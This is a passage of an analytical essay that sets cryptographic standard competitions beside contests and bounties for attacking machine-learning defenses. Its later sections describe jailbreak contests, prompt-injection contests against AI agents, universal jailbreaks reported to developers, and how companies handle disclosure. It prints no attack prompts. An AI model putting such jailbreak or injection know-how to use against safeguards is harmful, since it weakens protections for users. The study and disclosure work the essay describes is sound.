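| NIST post-quantum | Public-key encryption and signatures | 69, 26, 15, then 4 selected and 4 kept under study | 55 |

In its post-quantum process, NIST wanted several good algorithms instead of a single winner. In 2022 it selected Kyber for encryption and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for digital signatures, and it kept four other candidates under study. Researchers soon broke one of the four, SIKE. In August 2024 NIST published standards based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, and in March 2025 it chose HQC, another of the four, as a second encryption method in case Kyber fails.

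### The rules that drew attackers

NIST could easily act on a flaw in a candidate. When cryptanalysts attacked MAGENTA and LOKI97, no bank was using either cipher and no manufacturer had built either into a chip, so NIST could drop them. Acting on a flaw is much harder once people depend on an algorithm. Smid recalls that when NIST reviewed DES every five years, organizations with a lot of DES equipment tended to support keeping it. Since 2001 a NIST program has validated more than 5,770 implementations of AES, and a serious flaw found in AES today would affect all of them.

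Analysts and rival designers also had something to gain from finding flaws. NIST had no money for outside research, and Smid notes that a contract would probably have gone to one company and excluded everyone else. The agency offered the winner the honor of being chosen and analysts good subjects for papers and dissertations, but it worried that this would not be enough. Few academics had come to the first workshop, on NIST's own campus, so the agency scheduled later conferences next to established cryptography meetings that academics already had the budget to attend. Rival designers also improved their own chances with every cipher they eliminated.

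These rewards depend on publication, because an analyst gets no credit for a private report. In CAESAR, the competition that Bernstein organized, the committee selected algorithms on the basis of published analyses, and submitters who lobbied committee members privately could expect disqualification. CAESAR also required every team to analyze how someone could hide a weakness in its cipher, and to state that the designers had not hidden one. A dishonest designer could lie, but would still have to give an explanation that experts could examine.

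After the selection, analysts who had spread their time over 15 designs, and then over five, could concentrate on one. Breaking AES would also be worth far more to an analyst than breaking a losing candidate. Ronald Rivest, one of RC6's designers, had suggested that NIST encourage more analysis after choosing the winner, and analysts did continue, including those whose attacks reached eight and then all ten rounds in 2011. The competition gave AES a little over two years of public testing, about a tenth of what it has had by now. It was good at removing weak designs and focusing analysts on one, but most of the evidence for AES came later.

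### Too few cryptanalysts

Bernstein's main criticism is that only a limited number of people are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis. A competition attracts their attention, but it also creates dozens of new designs that compete for it. He therefore doubts that a typical candidate gets more analysis per year than a design proposed outside a competition.

The table gives an idea of how the burden of review grew. Candidates spent a combined 280 months under review in AES, 807 in SHA-3 and 1,725 in the post-quantum process. Because the later competitions also lasted longer, the average number of candidates under review at once rose more slowly, from 10 for AES to 17 for SHA-3 and 31 for the post-quantum process. Unless the number of available analysts also roughly tripled from AES to the post-quantum process, the average candidate received less attention each month. The post-quantum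 designs also rest on several different kinds of mathematics, so an expert in one kind may be little help with another.

Some experts thought that even the AES finalists had received too little analysis. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptographic algorithms at about the same time, told NIST that the effort spent on their security was "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. Matching that figure for all five finalists would have taken 85 person-years, or about 113 people working full time for the roughly nine months between the announcement of the finalists and the deadline for public comments. The last AES conference drew 230 participants, many interested mainly in speed or hardware, so the real effort almost certainly fell well short. The comparison is a little unfair if, as seems likely, IBM's figure includes the work of designing DES. Analysts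 have also had a quarter of a century since then to make up the difference.

The shortage affected eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, which turn a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits that the sender combines with the message. In the second phase, the organizers kept 27 candidates and asked cryptanalysts to concentrate on ten. One of the other 17, F-FCSR, reached the final selection of eight. Cryptanalysts then found an efficient attack that needed only 13 megabytes of the cipher's output, and the organizers removed F-FCSR five months after selecting it. It had survived for three years, but probably with much less scrutiny than those ten ciphers received.

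Bernstein suggests setting simpler security goals, recording which lines of attack experts have not yet explored, and extending the schedule until new attacks stop appearing. CAESAR took a year longer than planned, partly because submitters and cryptanalysts kept asking for more time. Bernstein wrote 59 months after it ended that nothing had publicly gone wrong with its selected ciphers, which leaves open the possibility of undisclosed problems.

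### Pressure for speed

Bernstein also argues that competitions give too much weight to speed. The fastest designs are often the weakest. For example, 512-bit RSA is faster than 2,048-bit RSA, but attackers can break it. Organizers respond by setting a minimum level of security, but the fastest design that appears to meet it may have little security margin if attacks improve. NIST said that security mattered most when it chose Rijndael as AES, yet it rated Serpent's security margin higher and criticized Serpent only for its performance.

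The candidates' speeds were uncertain. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt one block on a Pentium. The Twofish team reported 320 cycles on the same type of processor, probably because it had written a better program. Serpent took 1,800 cycles in Biham's figures and 800 in a later program by another researcher. NIST declined to list the fastest Serpent programs because finding them had taken about 1,000 hours of computer time, a trivial amount for a cipher that would run on millions of computers.

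There had been a similar argument about DES's key. When Diffie and Hellman proposed a longer one in 1976, representatives of two manufacturers objected that it might delay production by one or two years. DES remained a standard until 2005, and according to one study that Bernstein cites, 93 percent of its implementations appeared in 1980 or later, so the delay would have affected few users.

Speed does matter for security in one respect, because people may not use a cipher that is too slow. From 2015 Google required new Android phones to encrypt their storage, but exempted devices on which AES ran too slowly. These cheaper phones had to wait until 2019, when Google adopted a cipher about five times as fast on such hardware. A competition that ignored speed could leave many people with no encryption.

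Bernstein suspects that academic cryptographers have a further motive for keeping security margins small. They are paid mainly to publish, and they can publish both new designs and breaks of old ones. A rule that every cipher must have twice as many rounds as it seems to need would prevent most breaks and the many papers that report them. If he is right, the chance to publish, which drew analysts into the AES competition, also discourages cautious designs. He offers no direct evidence that anyone has kept a margin small for this reason, and the pressure for speed would explain the same behavior.

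### The timing attacks on AES

During the AES competition, NIST also wrongly accepted that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. AES replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. Many programs store this table, or a larger one derived from it, in memory, and the entry they look up depends on the secret key. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so some lookups take slightly longer than others. An attacker who can measure these differences may be able to work out the key.

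Both Rijndael's designers and NIST said that such table lookups were "not vulnerable to timing attacks". Cryptanalysts, including Bernstein, later showed that they were vulnerable, and Bernstein says the problem still causes security failures. Extra rounds don't help, because the attack exploits the program's running time rather than the cipher's mathematics. Many newer processors have AES instructions that avoid the table lookups.

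Participants at the Rome conference discussed timing attacks, and NIST credited the finalists that seemed to resist them. The error was to accept a general claim about table lookups that too few people had tested on real machines. Nearly all the other effort went into studying the cipher as a mathematical object. The long record of failed attacks on AES is evidence about that object, and much weaker evidence about the security of any particular program or device.

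### Algorithms chosen without a competition

Despite these complaints, Bernstein does not want to abolish competitions. He can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without one, though this proves little because far more algorithms have been selected that way. He also found surprisingly little research comparing the security risks of different selection methods. Two cases show more clearly what a competition adds.

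In 1993 the US government proposed SKIPJACK, a secret cipher designed by NSA. It would run only inside a tamper-resistant chip, and officials with a court order could recover the keys. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study the cipher, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid says this changed few minds. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-recovery system around the cipher. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its 80-bit key. The five experts may well have been right, but other people could not check their work before then, and few customers bought the chip.

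Dual EC DRBG was worse. It generates the random-looking numbers that cryptographic software needs to make keys. NSA promoted it, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard with three other generators. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is very hard. The generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the bits of the point sQ, and computes its next secret number from the point sP.

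The generator is weak because whoever chose P and Q could have picked them so that P = dQ for a number d they knew. Anyone who knows d can multiply the published point sQ by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each point, so an attacker must try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Everyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which nobody knows how to do.

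Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out publicly in 2007. They could not show that anybody knew d, and the standard did not explain where the points came from. NIST left the generator in place until 2013, when leaked NSA documents revealed a program to influence commercial encryption standards. It then advised people to stop using Dual EC DRBG and withdrew it in 2014. That year, an outside committee that advises NIST called for open competitions where appropriate.

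A competition might not have kept NSA out. The agency could have entered through a consultant, as Bernstein warns, and it had already shaped DES, the only entry in an earlier contest. But under the CAESAR rules, a team that submitted Dual EC DRBG would have had to explain its choice of points, and rival teams would have had good reason to attack the explanation. Dual EC DRBG was also far slower than the other three generators in the standard. Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw without a competition, only a year after the standard appeared. By then NIST could not drop the design as easily as it had dropped LOKI97, and it acted only six years later, after a leak of secret documents.

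## Public contests and outside attacks on machine learning defenses

Machine learning researchers have run public contests for defenses since at least 2017, and a few companies pay outsiders to attack their chatbots. Most of these efforts rank attackers or compare products that companies have already built. None has ended, as the AES competition did, with one published design that everyone could keep attacking.

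### The 2017 contest

Google Brain organized a contest for the 2017 machine learning conference NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that a researcher who proposes a defense can't easily tell whether it works or just hasn't been tested against the right attack. The organizers therefore had independent teams write the attacks.

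Teams submitted attack and defense programs. An attack program altered photographs so that a classifier it had no access to would mislabel them. In a separate track, the attack had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label. A defense program tried to label the altered photographs correctly. An attack could change each color value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, with the limit chosen at random for each batch of pictures. The organizers kept the 5,000 pictures for the final round secret so that nobody could tune a program to them. They received 156 attacks and 107 defenses, and ran them against each other on 100 rented machines.

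A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its defense used a neural network to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reached the classifier. It correctly labeled 95.3 percent of 725,000 pictures altered by 145 attack programs, but only 11.8 percent of those altered by the most damaging program. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 percent, came 24th. Worst-case accuracy is a better measure of security, but the organizers calculated it only after the contest and did not use it in the rankings.

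The attackers could neither see the defenses nor send them test pictures, so they had to rely on the fact that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others. According to Sharma and Le (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, the rules then required every team to publish its code, and entrants in a nearly identical contest the next year could build on that code. Sharma and Le won both of the later contest's attack tracks.

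Publication also exposed the winning defense to attackers who knew how it worked. In April 2018, about six months after the deadline, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reported in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that they had reduced its accuracy to 0 percent, using an existing attack without modification and staying within the smallest of the contest's four limits. The designers had claimed security only against attackers who did not know about the defense, and Athalye and Carlini replied that such a claim is not useful.

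The organizers of eSTREAM removed F-FCSR from their list when something similar happened to it. The 2017 contest had already ended and had no such list, so its ranking stood.

### A prize for 90 days without a break

Several Google Brain researchers then designed a contest much closer to a cryptographic one, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). A defense is a classifier that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. The attacker may submit any picture, however different from existing ones. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives one label and at least three human judges all agree that the picture obviously shows the other object.

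This rule avoids the labeling problem in earlier definitions because people decide the right answer for each submitted picture. It works only because the task is so easy. Classifiers could already do it perfectly on ordinary photographs. To stop defenders from winning with a model that never answers, the plan required correct answers on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures.

Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, and a review board could reject code that was too obscure to read. Each new defense had to withstand every attack already submitted. The board would pick promising defenses and offer a small prize for breaking each one, and a confident team could fund the prize for its own defense. The organizers would publish all attacks at the end of each week. Half of the prize pool would go to the first defense to last 90 days, and nobody connected with the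 contest could win anything.

The 90-day rule was the weak point. If attackers have a 30 percent chance per month of breaking a flawed defense, as in the earlier illustration of the monthly filter, the defense lasts 90 days about a third of the time. If there were ten flawed defenses, the chance that at least one would last long enough to win is about 98 percent. The AES organizers also started with many candidates, but analysts kept attacking the winner for decades. The bird-or-bicycle plan did not say what would happen to a defense after it won.

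As far as the public record shows, the contest never got past its warm-up, which used three fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues warned that a useless defense could pass parts of the warm-up, and gave an example that stopped two of the attacks by adding a little random noise and rounding the outputs. In December 2019 two researchers submitted a model that scored 100 percent on every warm-up test. On the front page of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* repository, the organizers announced that they were checking the result and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". The repository's catalog entry on Ecosyste.ms dates that notice to April 2020 and the last change to the repository to September 2020.

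### RobustBench and its standard attack

The contest that has lasted is the RobustBench leaderboard. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier contests had closed on fixed dates and so recorded only the best defenses of the time, and that an existing website for collecting attacks on published defenses received too few submissions. RobustBench therefore runs its own attacks on every entry and accepts better ones from outsiders.

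RobustBench fixes the threat model in advance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures, an attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The organizers run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning for each defense, and publish the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Many of the models can be downloaded, so anyone can try to lower that figure with a better attack.

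The leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues excludes classifiers that hide their gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because testing such defenses properly requires an attack written for each one. The organizers acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable numbers to accepting every kind of defense. NIST was similarly wary of designs that analysts could not easily understand.

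In April 2026 the best model on RobustBench labeled 73.71 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. Another model had led with 75.28 percent until an outside attack cut its score to 73.10 percent, which put it in second place. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still called that model the most robust, using its AutoAttack figure. RobustBench keeps broken defenses on its leaderboard. Four of them, two from leading conferences, rank at the bottom with scores between 0 and 1.35 percent, beside an ordinary classifier that scores 0.

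Bunzel also calculated how much the defenses reduce accuracy. The 98 models he studied labeled 87.5 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly on average, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from the models' designs. The gap shrank to 7.6 points when he compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

The leaderboard has something like a cipher design that has survived years of attack. Researchers routinely test new attacks on two early adversarially trained models, which Croce and colleagues describe as widely accepted defenses that have withstood many thorough evaluations. Both models are public and have been unchanged for years. One of them, from 2018, keeps 44 percent accuracy on RobustBench. Its record is fairly good evidence for a precise but rather modest claim, that nobody can push its accuracy far below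 44 percent under the benchmark's rules. Croce and colleagues also warn that, with so few targets, some attacks may have become specialized against these two models.

Researchers eventually standardized an attack, AutoAttack, and new papers on image classifiers now routinely report the classifier's score against it. But nobody adopts the top-ranked model as the approved classifier. The newest models in the April 2026 ranking date from 2024.

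### The Gray Swan arena and the contests of 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people attack language models with written prompts. In late 2024 it held a championship with 25 anonymized models. A model counted as jailbroken once a single participant had made it produce every harmful reply in a set. Twenty-three were jailbroken. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), co-written by a Gray Swan co-founder, reports that the only two models to show real resistance, cygnet-bulwark and cygnet-knox, were Gray Swan's own.

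Hiding the names kept participants from favoring or avoiding anybody's model. But Gray Swan ran the platform and entered the contest, so it knew in advance what kind of test its models would face. The result may be fair, but outsiders can't easily check. NSA stayed out of the AES competition partly to avoid this kind of suspicion. The article also gives no figure for how often the two models refused harmless requests, a usual side effect of strict filters.

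Later contests targeted agents, models that can act through software, for example by reading email or sending money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants competed for cash and the organizers added the participants' attacks to public benchmarks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a contest with 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Each participant saw the models under a different set of random names, so nobody could pick a target by reputation. The main part lasted two weeks, which would have allowed about one day per model if participants had divided their time evenly.

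Gray Swan held further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. The partners include the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart, and several of the developers whose models are under attack. Reflection and other developers are also paying for a three-week public bounty on prompt injection against the agent software that customers use. The report, written by a sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

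AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a smaller 2026 contest with a different aim, has each team run a chatbot filter and try to get past the other teams' filters. The organizers mix the attacks with about 60,000 harmless queries over two hours, and a team does worse if it blocks too many of the harmless queries. AI Village, a group of security practitioners, argues that attackers will eventually get past every such filter, so it wants teams to measure how long that takes and how quickly they respond. A team that follows this advice keeps changing its filter, so it has little use for a long record of failed attacks on one version.

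Prizes in these contests are usually small. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge offered $250 in computing credits to each of the top 20 teams in three tracks, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* page. The contest for human attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a re-evaluation of published defenses, paid its top seven competitors a total of $14,600, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

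### Ranking products and choosing a design

The table compares the kinds of contest on the same questions. The last row covers private programs in which a company pays selected outsiders to attack its chatbot.

| Contest | Is the target public and fixed? | Do designs compete for selection? | What do attackers get? | Are breaks published? | What happens to a broken defense? | Does a standard result? |
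|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Yes | Papers and reputation | Yes | NIST drops it | Yes |
| 2017 contest | Fixed, and public afterwards | They are ranked | A ranking | Yes, later | The ranking stands | No |
| Bird or bicycle (planned) | Yes | For a prize | Cash | Every week | It cannot win | No |
| RobustBench | Mostly | They are ranked | Credit | Yes | Its score falls | Only for the attack |
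| Gray Swan arena | Mostly not | No | Cash | Partly | Its owner decides | No |
| Company bounties | No | No | Usually cash | Only with consent | Its owner decides | No |

Only one cipher could win the AES competition. Entrants had to publish everything about their designs to be considered, and the winning designers gave up control of their cipher, which anyone could use and attack for free. A company that enters its chatbot in the Gray Swan arena already has customers. It enters to find weaknesses and perhaps to rank well, and has no reason to let rivals use its filter. It keeps retraining the model after the contest.

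In the slides for his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called AES "basically perfect" but wrote that people in his own field "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads". He saw progress in one area, evaluating defenses, which researchers had become good at when they tried hard. The contests fit that description fairly well, since they have improved attacks much more than they have improved anything a defender could adopt.

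### What outsiders may test and whom they can tell

Anyone can download the AES standard, attack the cipher on their own computer and publish what they find without asking permission. An outsider who attacks a commercial chatbot, however, sends messages to the company's machines under the company's terms, which normally forbid attempts to get harmful replies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe what happens when outside researchers try to report jailbreaks. Both have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks and tried to report them, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.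 Researchers must apply to join and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company grades their work against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, but neither has room to describe the jailbreak method. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

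Anthropic has a more open program for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on its Claude Fable 5 model. It pays nothing, but anyone may submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic set up the program after the US government had suspended access to the model, reportedly because of such a jailbreak. They suspect that outside pressure explains the program's greater openness better than the size of the risk does.

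Developers have a good reason to withhold details that cryptographers seldom have. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, at least until the company fixes it, whereas the biclique attack on AES was harmless to publish because nobody could carry it out. Google says repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a promise to fix each reported jailbreak quickly might be hard to keep. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

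Other motives serve the companies more than the public. A company that advertises its resistance to attack is hurt by admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak, yet the company itself judges whether an attack succeeded. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence, so it may be safer for a company not to answer reports at all.

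Whatever the motive, keeping successful attacks secret makes the lack of published flaws weaker evidence that a defense is secure. In the earlier illustration, analysts published 90 percent of the flaws, and a design with no published flaw had about a 9 percent chance of being flawed. If nondisclosure agreements keep half of those findings secret and the flaws remain, the chance rises to about 35 percent. If the company quietly repairs the flaws, its users are safer, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

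Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes now:

1. Nondisclosure agreements should cover the exact prompts and harmful replies, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected companies.
2. Each company should publish its criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
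3. Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm, in place of one- or two-month windows for particular products.
4. Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and on ways to stop them.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, based on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would accept reports from anyone it had vetted, grade them on a common scale, and tell all affected companies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the companies supply, and release figures on the number of jailbreaks in each model and how long the repairs took. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

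The first proposal could do the most for public trust at the least risk, because a statement like "one researcher found a universal jailbreak in the March version" gives attackers very little help. The clearinghouse is harder to carry out because its large collection of working attacks would make it a target for theft, and because it depends on companies joining a system that publishes their failures. An embargo also achieves less if the repair leaves close variants of the attack working.

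### A contest on AES lines

Organizers who wanted to copy the AES competition would need a target they could safely publish. They could ask entrants to submit only a filter. A filter only labels text as acceptable or not, so its weights are much less dangerous than those of a capable chatbot, although attackers could practice on a copy. The organizers could put each filter in front of a small chatbot that knows some harmless secrets, such as recipes for invented substances, and challenge attackers to extract them. Judges could check the answers against a list. Successful attacks would reveal nothing dangerous, so attackers could publish them at once.

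The remaining rules could come from NIST and from the bird-or-bicycle plan. The organizers would publish draft requirements for comment, then set the number of messages an attacker may send, the share of secrets an attacker must extract for a break, and the share of harmless requests a filter may refuse. They would not submit defenses themselves. Each team would submit its weights, its training procedure and its analysis of possible attacks, and could not change its submission until the next stage. After about a year of published attacks, the organizers would keep perhaps five of 15 candidates.

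The organizers of a contest for machine learning defenses would also need the right to choose no winner. NIST could expect at least one of 15 serious ciphers to be good enough. But after years of work, the best classifier on RobustBench still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures, even under a narrow threat model.

The cost depends mainly on who pays the attackers. Computing is cheap. The winning defense of 2017 took about 51 seconds per 100 pictures, or roughly 103 hours for all 725,000. At an assumed $2 per machine-hour, running a hundred such defenses would cost about $20,000. Language models would cost more to run, but computing would probably still be a small part of the total. Grading by people could be expensive. If three experts each graded 10,000 submissions at ten minutes apiece and $100 an hour, grading would cost $500,000. The invented secrets would avoid most of that cost.

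If a skilled person costs $250,000 a year, five staff for three years would cost $3.75 million. Giving each of five finalists the 17 person-years that IBM spent on DES would cost another $21 million. The contest would cost about $25 million in total, or about $4 million if researchers attacked the candidates while their universities paid them, as most did for AES. At the same rate, the $14,600 in ranked prizes from the 2025 contest would pay one attacker for three weeks.

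AES works the same way in a bank and in a telephone, but a company that adopted a contest's winning filter would want to retrain it on its own list of dangerous subjects. The company would then be using weights that nobody had attacked. The contest could standardize the training procedure, which analysts could study for years, but each company's filter would still need its own tests. The organizers could make those tests more informative by retraining the winner several times on different invented secrets and checking whether an attack on one copy also works on the others.

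## Security margins and attacks on weakened versions

A contest that ends without a break doesn't show how close the attackers came. For ciphers and hash functions, analysts can measure this by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the number of rounds between the strongest version they can attack and the version in use. A learned defense has no rounds to remove, so its developers need some other way to measure how close attackers are to breaking it.

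### How to attack a shortened cipher

The most productive attacks on shortened AES deal separately with the middle rounds and the outer ones. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, 2026) explains the method for non-cryptanalysts. An attacker takes 256 messages, each one 16-byte block long, that differ only in the first byte, which takes every possible value. She follows them through four rounds and writes down the first byte of each result, which gives a list of 256 bytes. If four rounds behaved like a random function, 2^2048 lists would be possible. In 2008 Demirci and Selçuk showed that 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list, so at most 2^200 lists can occur.

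The attacker can compute these lists in advance and store them in a table. To attack seven rounds, she places the four-round piece in the middle, with one round before it and two after. Working through the outer rounds requires nine bytes of key material, so she has only 2^72 guesses to try. For each guess, she checks whether the resulting list is in the table. If it is missing, the guess was wrong; otherwise it was almost certainly right.

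The table was the obstacle, because computing its 2^200 lists takes far more work than trying all 2^128 keys. Other researchers found ways to shrink it, and by 2010 the whole attack on seven rounds of AES with a 128-bit key took 2^116 operations. Derbez, Fouque and Jean reduced this to 2^99 in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013). They also attacked eight of the twelve rounds used with a 192-bit key and nine of the fourteen used with a 256-bit key. Each additional round adds unknown key bytes, and the attacker soon has to guess so many that trying every key would be faster.

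By this measure, the 128-bit version has a margin of three rounds. This excludes the 2011 attacks on eight rounds and on all ten, which were only about nine times and 3.7 times as fast as exhaustive search. Counting them would leave AES with no margin. Cryptographers usually judge the margin by attacks that are much faster than exhaustive search, but they have no fixed rule for how much faster an attack must be.

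### The margins of AES, Serpent, Salsa20 and SHA-3

Bernstein compares three ciphers by how many rounds each needs so that no known attack takes substantially fewer than 2^128 operations. He also counts the bit operations needed to encrypt each bit of a long message. The table's operation count for full Salsa20 is scaled up from his counts for shorter versions.

| Cipher | Rounds needed | Rounds in use | Cost with needed rounds | Cost with all rounds |
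|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 12 | 32 | 75 | 201 |
| Rijndael (AES, 128-bit key) | 8 | 10 | 160 | about 200 |
| Salsa20 | 8 | 20 | 54 | about 130 |

On this measure Serpent and AES require the same amount of computation, but Serpent has 2.7 times as many rounds as it seems to need, while AES has only 1.25 times as many. Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, was faster in software because processors could already do its table lookups quickly. Salsa20 looks best, but Bernstein designed it, and he calls the comparison unfair because he was working years after Serpent and could learn from it.

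SHA-3 has a different margin for each kind of attack. *Too Much Crypto*, by Aumasson (2019), a cryptographer who helped design the SHA-3 finalist BLAKE, reviews the results. Researchers have produced real collisions for five of SHA-3's 24 rounds, which took 20 days on graphics processors for the version with 256-bit outputs. They reached six rounds only on a weaker, nonstandard variant. Finding an input that matches a given output is harder, and attacks on that problem had reached four rounds and still needed 2^239 operations, compared with 2^256 for brute force.

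Keccak entered the SHA-3 competition with 18 rounds. Its designers added six more after analysts showed how to find sets of inputs to the full 18-round version whose outputs add up to zero. Such sets would be harder to find for a random function, but nobody knows how to use them to forge anything. Aumasson considers this type of attack close to meaningless, though he thinks the extra rounds were probably justified at the time, when its consequences were unclear.

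### Early warning

Analysts had attacked seven rounds of AES by 2000, and apart from the two attacks of 2011, the record for the 128-bit version is still seven. The work needed to attack a given number of rounds has fallen a great deal, as the table shows. The table combines figures from the slides for Aumasson's talk on his paper with those from Nasr and Carlini.

| Rounds of AES | Operations needed |
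|---|---|
| 5 | 2^45 (1998), 2^35 (2000), 2^16 (2019) |
| 6 | 2^72 (1998), 2^44 (2000) |
| 7 (128-bit key) | 2^116 (2010), 2^99 (2013), about 2^90 (2026) |

An ordinary laptop could do the computation for the 2019 attack on five rounds almost instantly. If attackers reached eight rounds with a similar saving in computation, users would still have two rounds of security margin and probably years to change ciphers.

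Cryptanalysts can anticipate attacks on a design because attacks tend to advance in steps. According to Bernstein, one analyst typically extends an attack from one design to a similar one, and another analyst then extends it to a third. The first analyst may already have noted the resemblance to the third design in print, as happened with MD5.

In 2010, researchers found a way to avoid guessing a key byte that only changes the order of the 256 values in the attacker's list. They ignored the order and recorded how often each value occurred. The attacker still had to guess nine other key bytes, and in 2026 Nasr and Carlini removed one of them. That byte affects the list through AES's substitution table. The formula behind the table gives AES provable resistance to differential cryptanalysis, but it also makes the unknown byte's effect regular enough to cancel out. The new attack needs 256 times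 fewer guesses and, after accounting for some extra work on each guess, is roughly 200 to 800 times as fast as the 2013 attack.

A language model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the improvement. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), Nasr and Carlini directed it to attack seven-round AES and rejected easier targets, and one run produced the central idea after three days. Nasr and Carlini, who work at Anthropic, the model's developer, then spent several hundred hours checking the claims and writing the paper. They could not run an attack of 2^90 operations, so they tested the method on a miniature AES with 24-bit blocks and separately timed the main steps of the full attack. If models keep producing credible attacks this quickly, the shortage of cryptanalysts that Bernstein describes may become a shortage of people to check the results.

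The attack is not a practical threat because it needs 2^105 blocks of data, as Callas (2026) notes in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list. That is 2^109 bytes, about 137 billion times the hard-drive capacity that manufacturers shipped in 2016. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also says that the result affects no production system.

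### How much margin is worth paying for

Aumasson thinks that most ciphers and hash functions have too many rounds. Designers set the number when they know least about their design, and they set it high because a single attack could eliminate the design from a competition. Hardly anyone revisits the number later. He suspects that the people with the expertise to argue for fewer rounds gain nothing from faster encryption.

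Jean-Philippe Aumasson's "Too Much Crypto" proposed nine rounds instead of ten for AES with a 128-bit key, ten instead of 24 for SHA-3, and eight instead of 20 for ChaCha, a successor to Salsa20 that protects much web traffic. With these changes, AES would run 1.1 times as fast, SHA-3 2.4 times and ChaCha 2.5 times.

Aumasson sees most attacks on shortened versions of a cipher as good news. An analyst who breaks one more round than before has usually failed to break the full cipher, and can publish that failure only by presenting it as progress. Aumasson would call a cipher "broken" only if someone could carry out the attack now or soon. A cipher with a 128-bit key that can be broken in 2^100 operations would be "wounded", which might justify replacing it. He expects attacks on modern designs to level off because the obvious techniques have already produced most of the results they can.

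One of his illustrations is wrong, at least in the version of January 2020. He imagines an attack on AES that needs 2^100 operations, and an attacker with ten billion processor cores that each test ten billion keys a second. He says she would need more than 12,000 years for a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key, but she would need about 12,000 seconds, or a little over three hours. Nobody has such a machine, and the full attack would take about 400 years, so he may still be right that an attack of this size would do little harm. But the example leaves a much smaller margin against further improvements in attacks than he suggests.

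Bernstein takes the opposite view. He thinks designers are overconfident about what they might have missed, and that larger margins would have stopped many past attacks. He advises finding the most efficient design that seems secure enough, then using as many rounds as users' performance limits allow. For instance, a user with a limit of 80 bit operations per bit could run 12 rounds of Salsa20, four more than it needs to resist known attacks.

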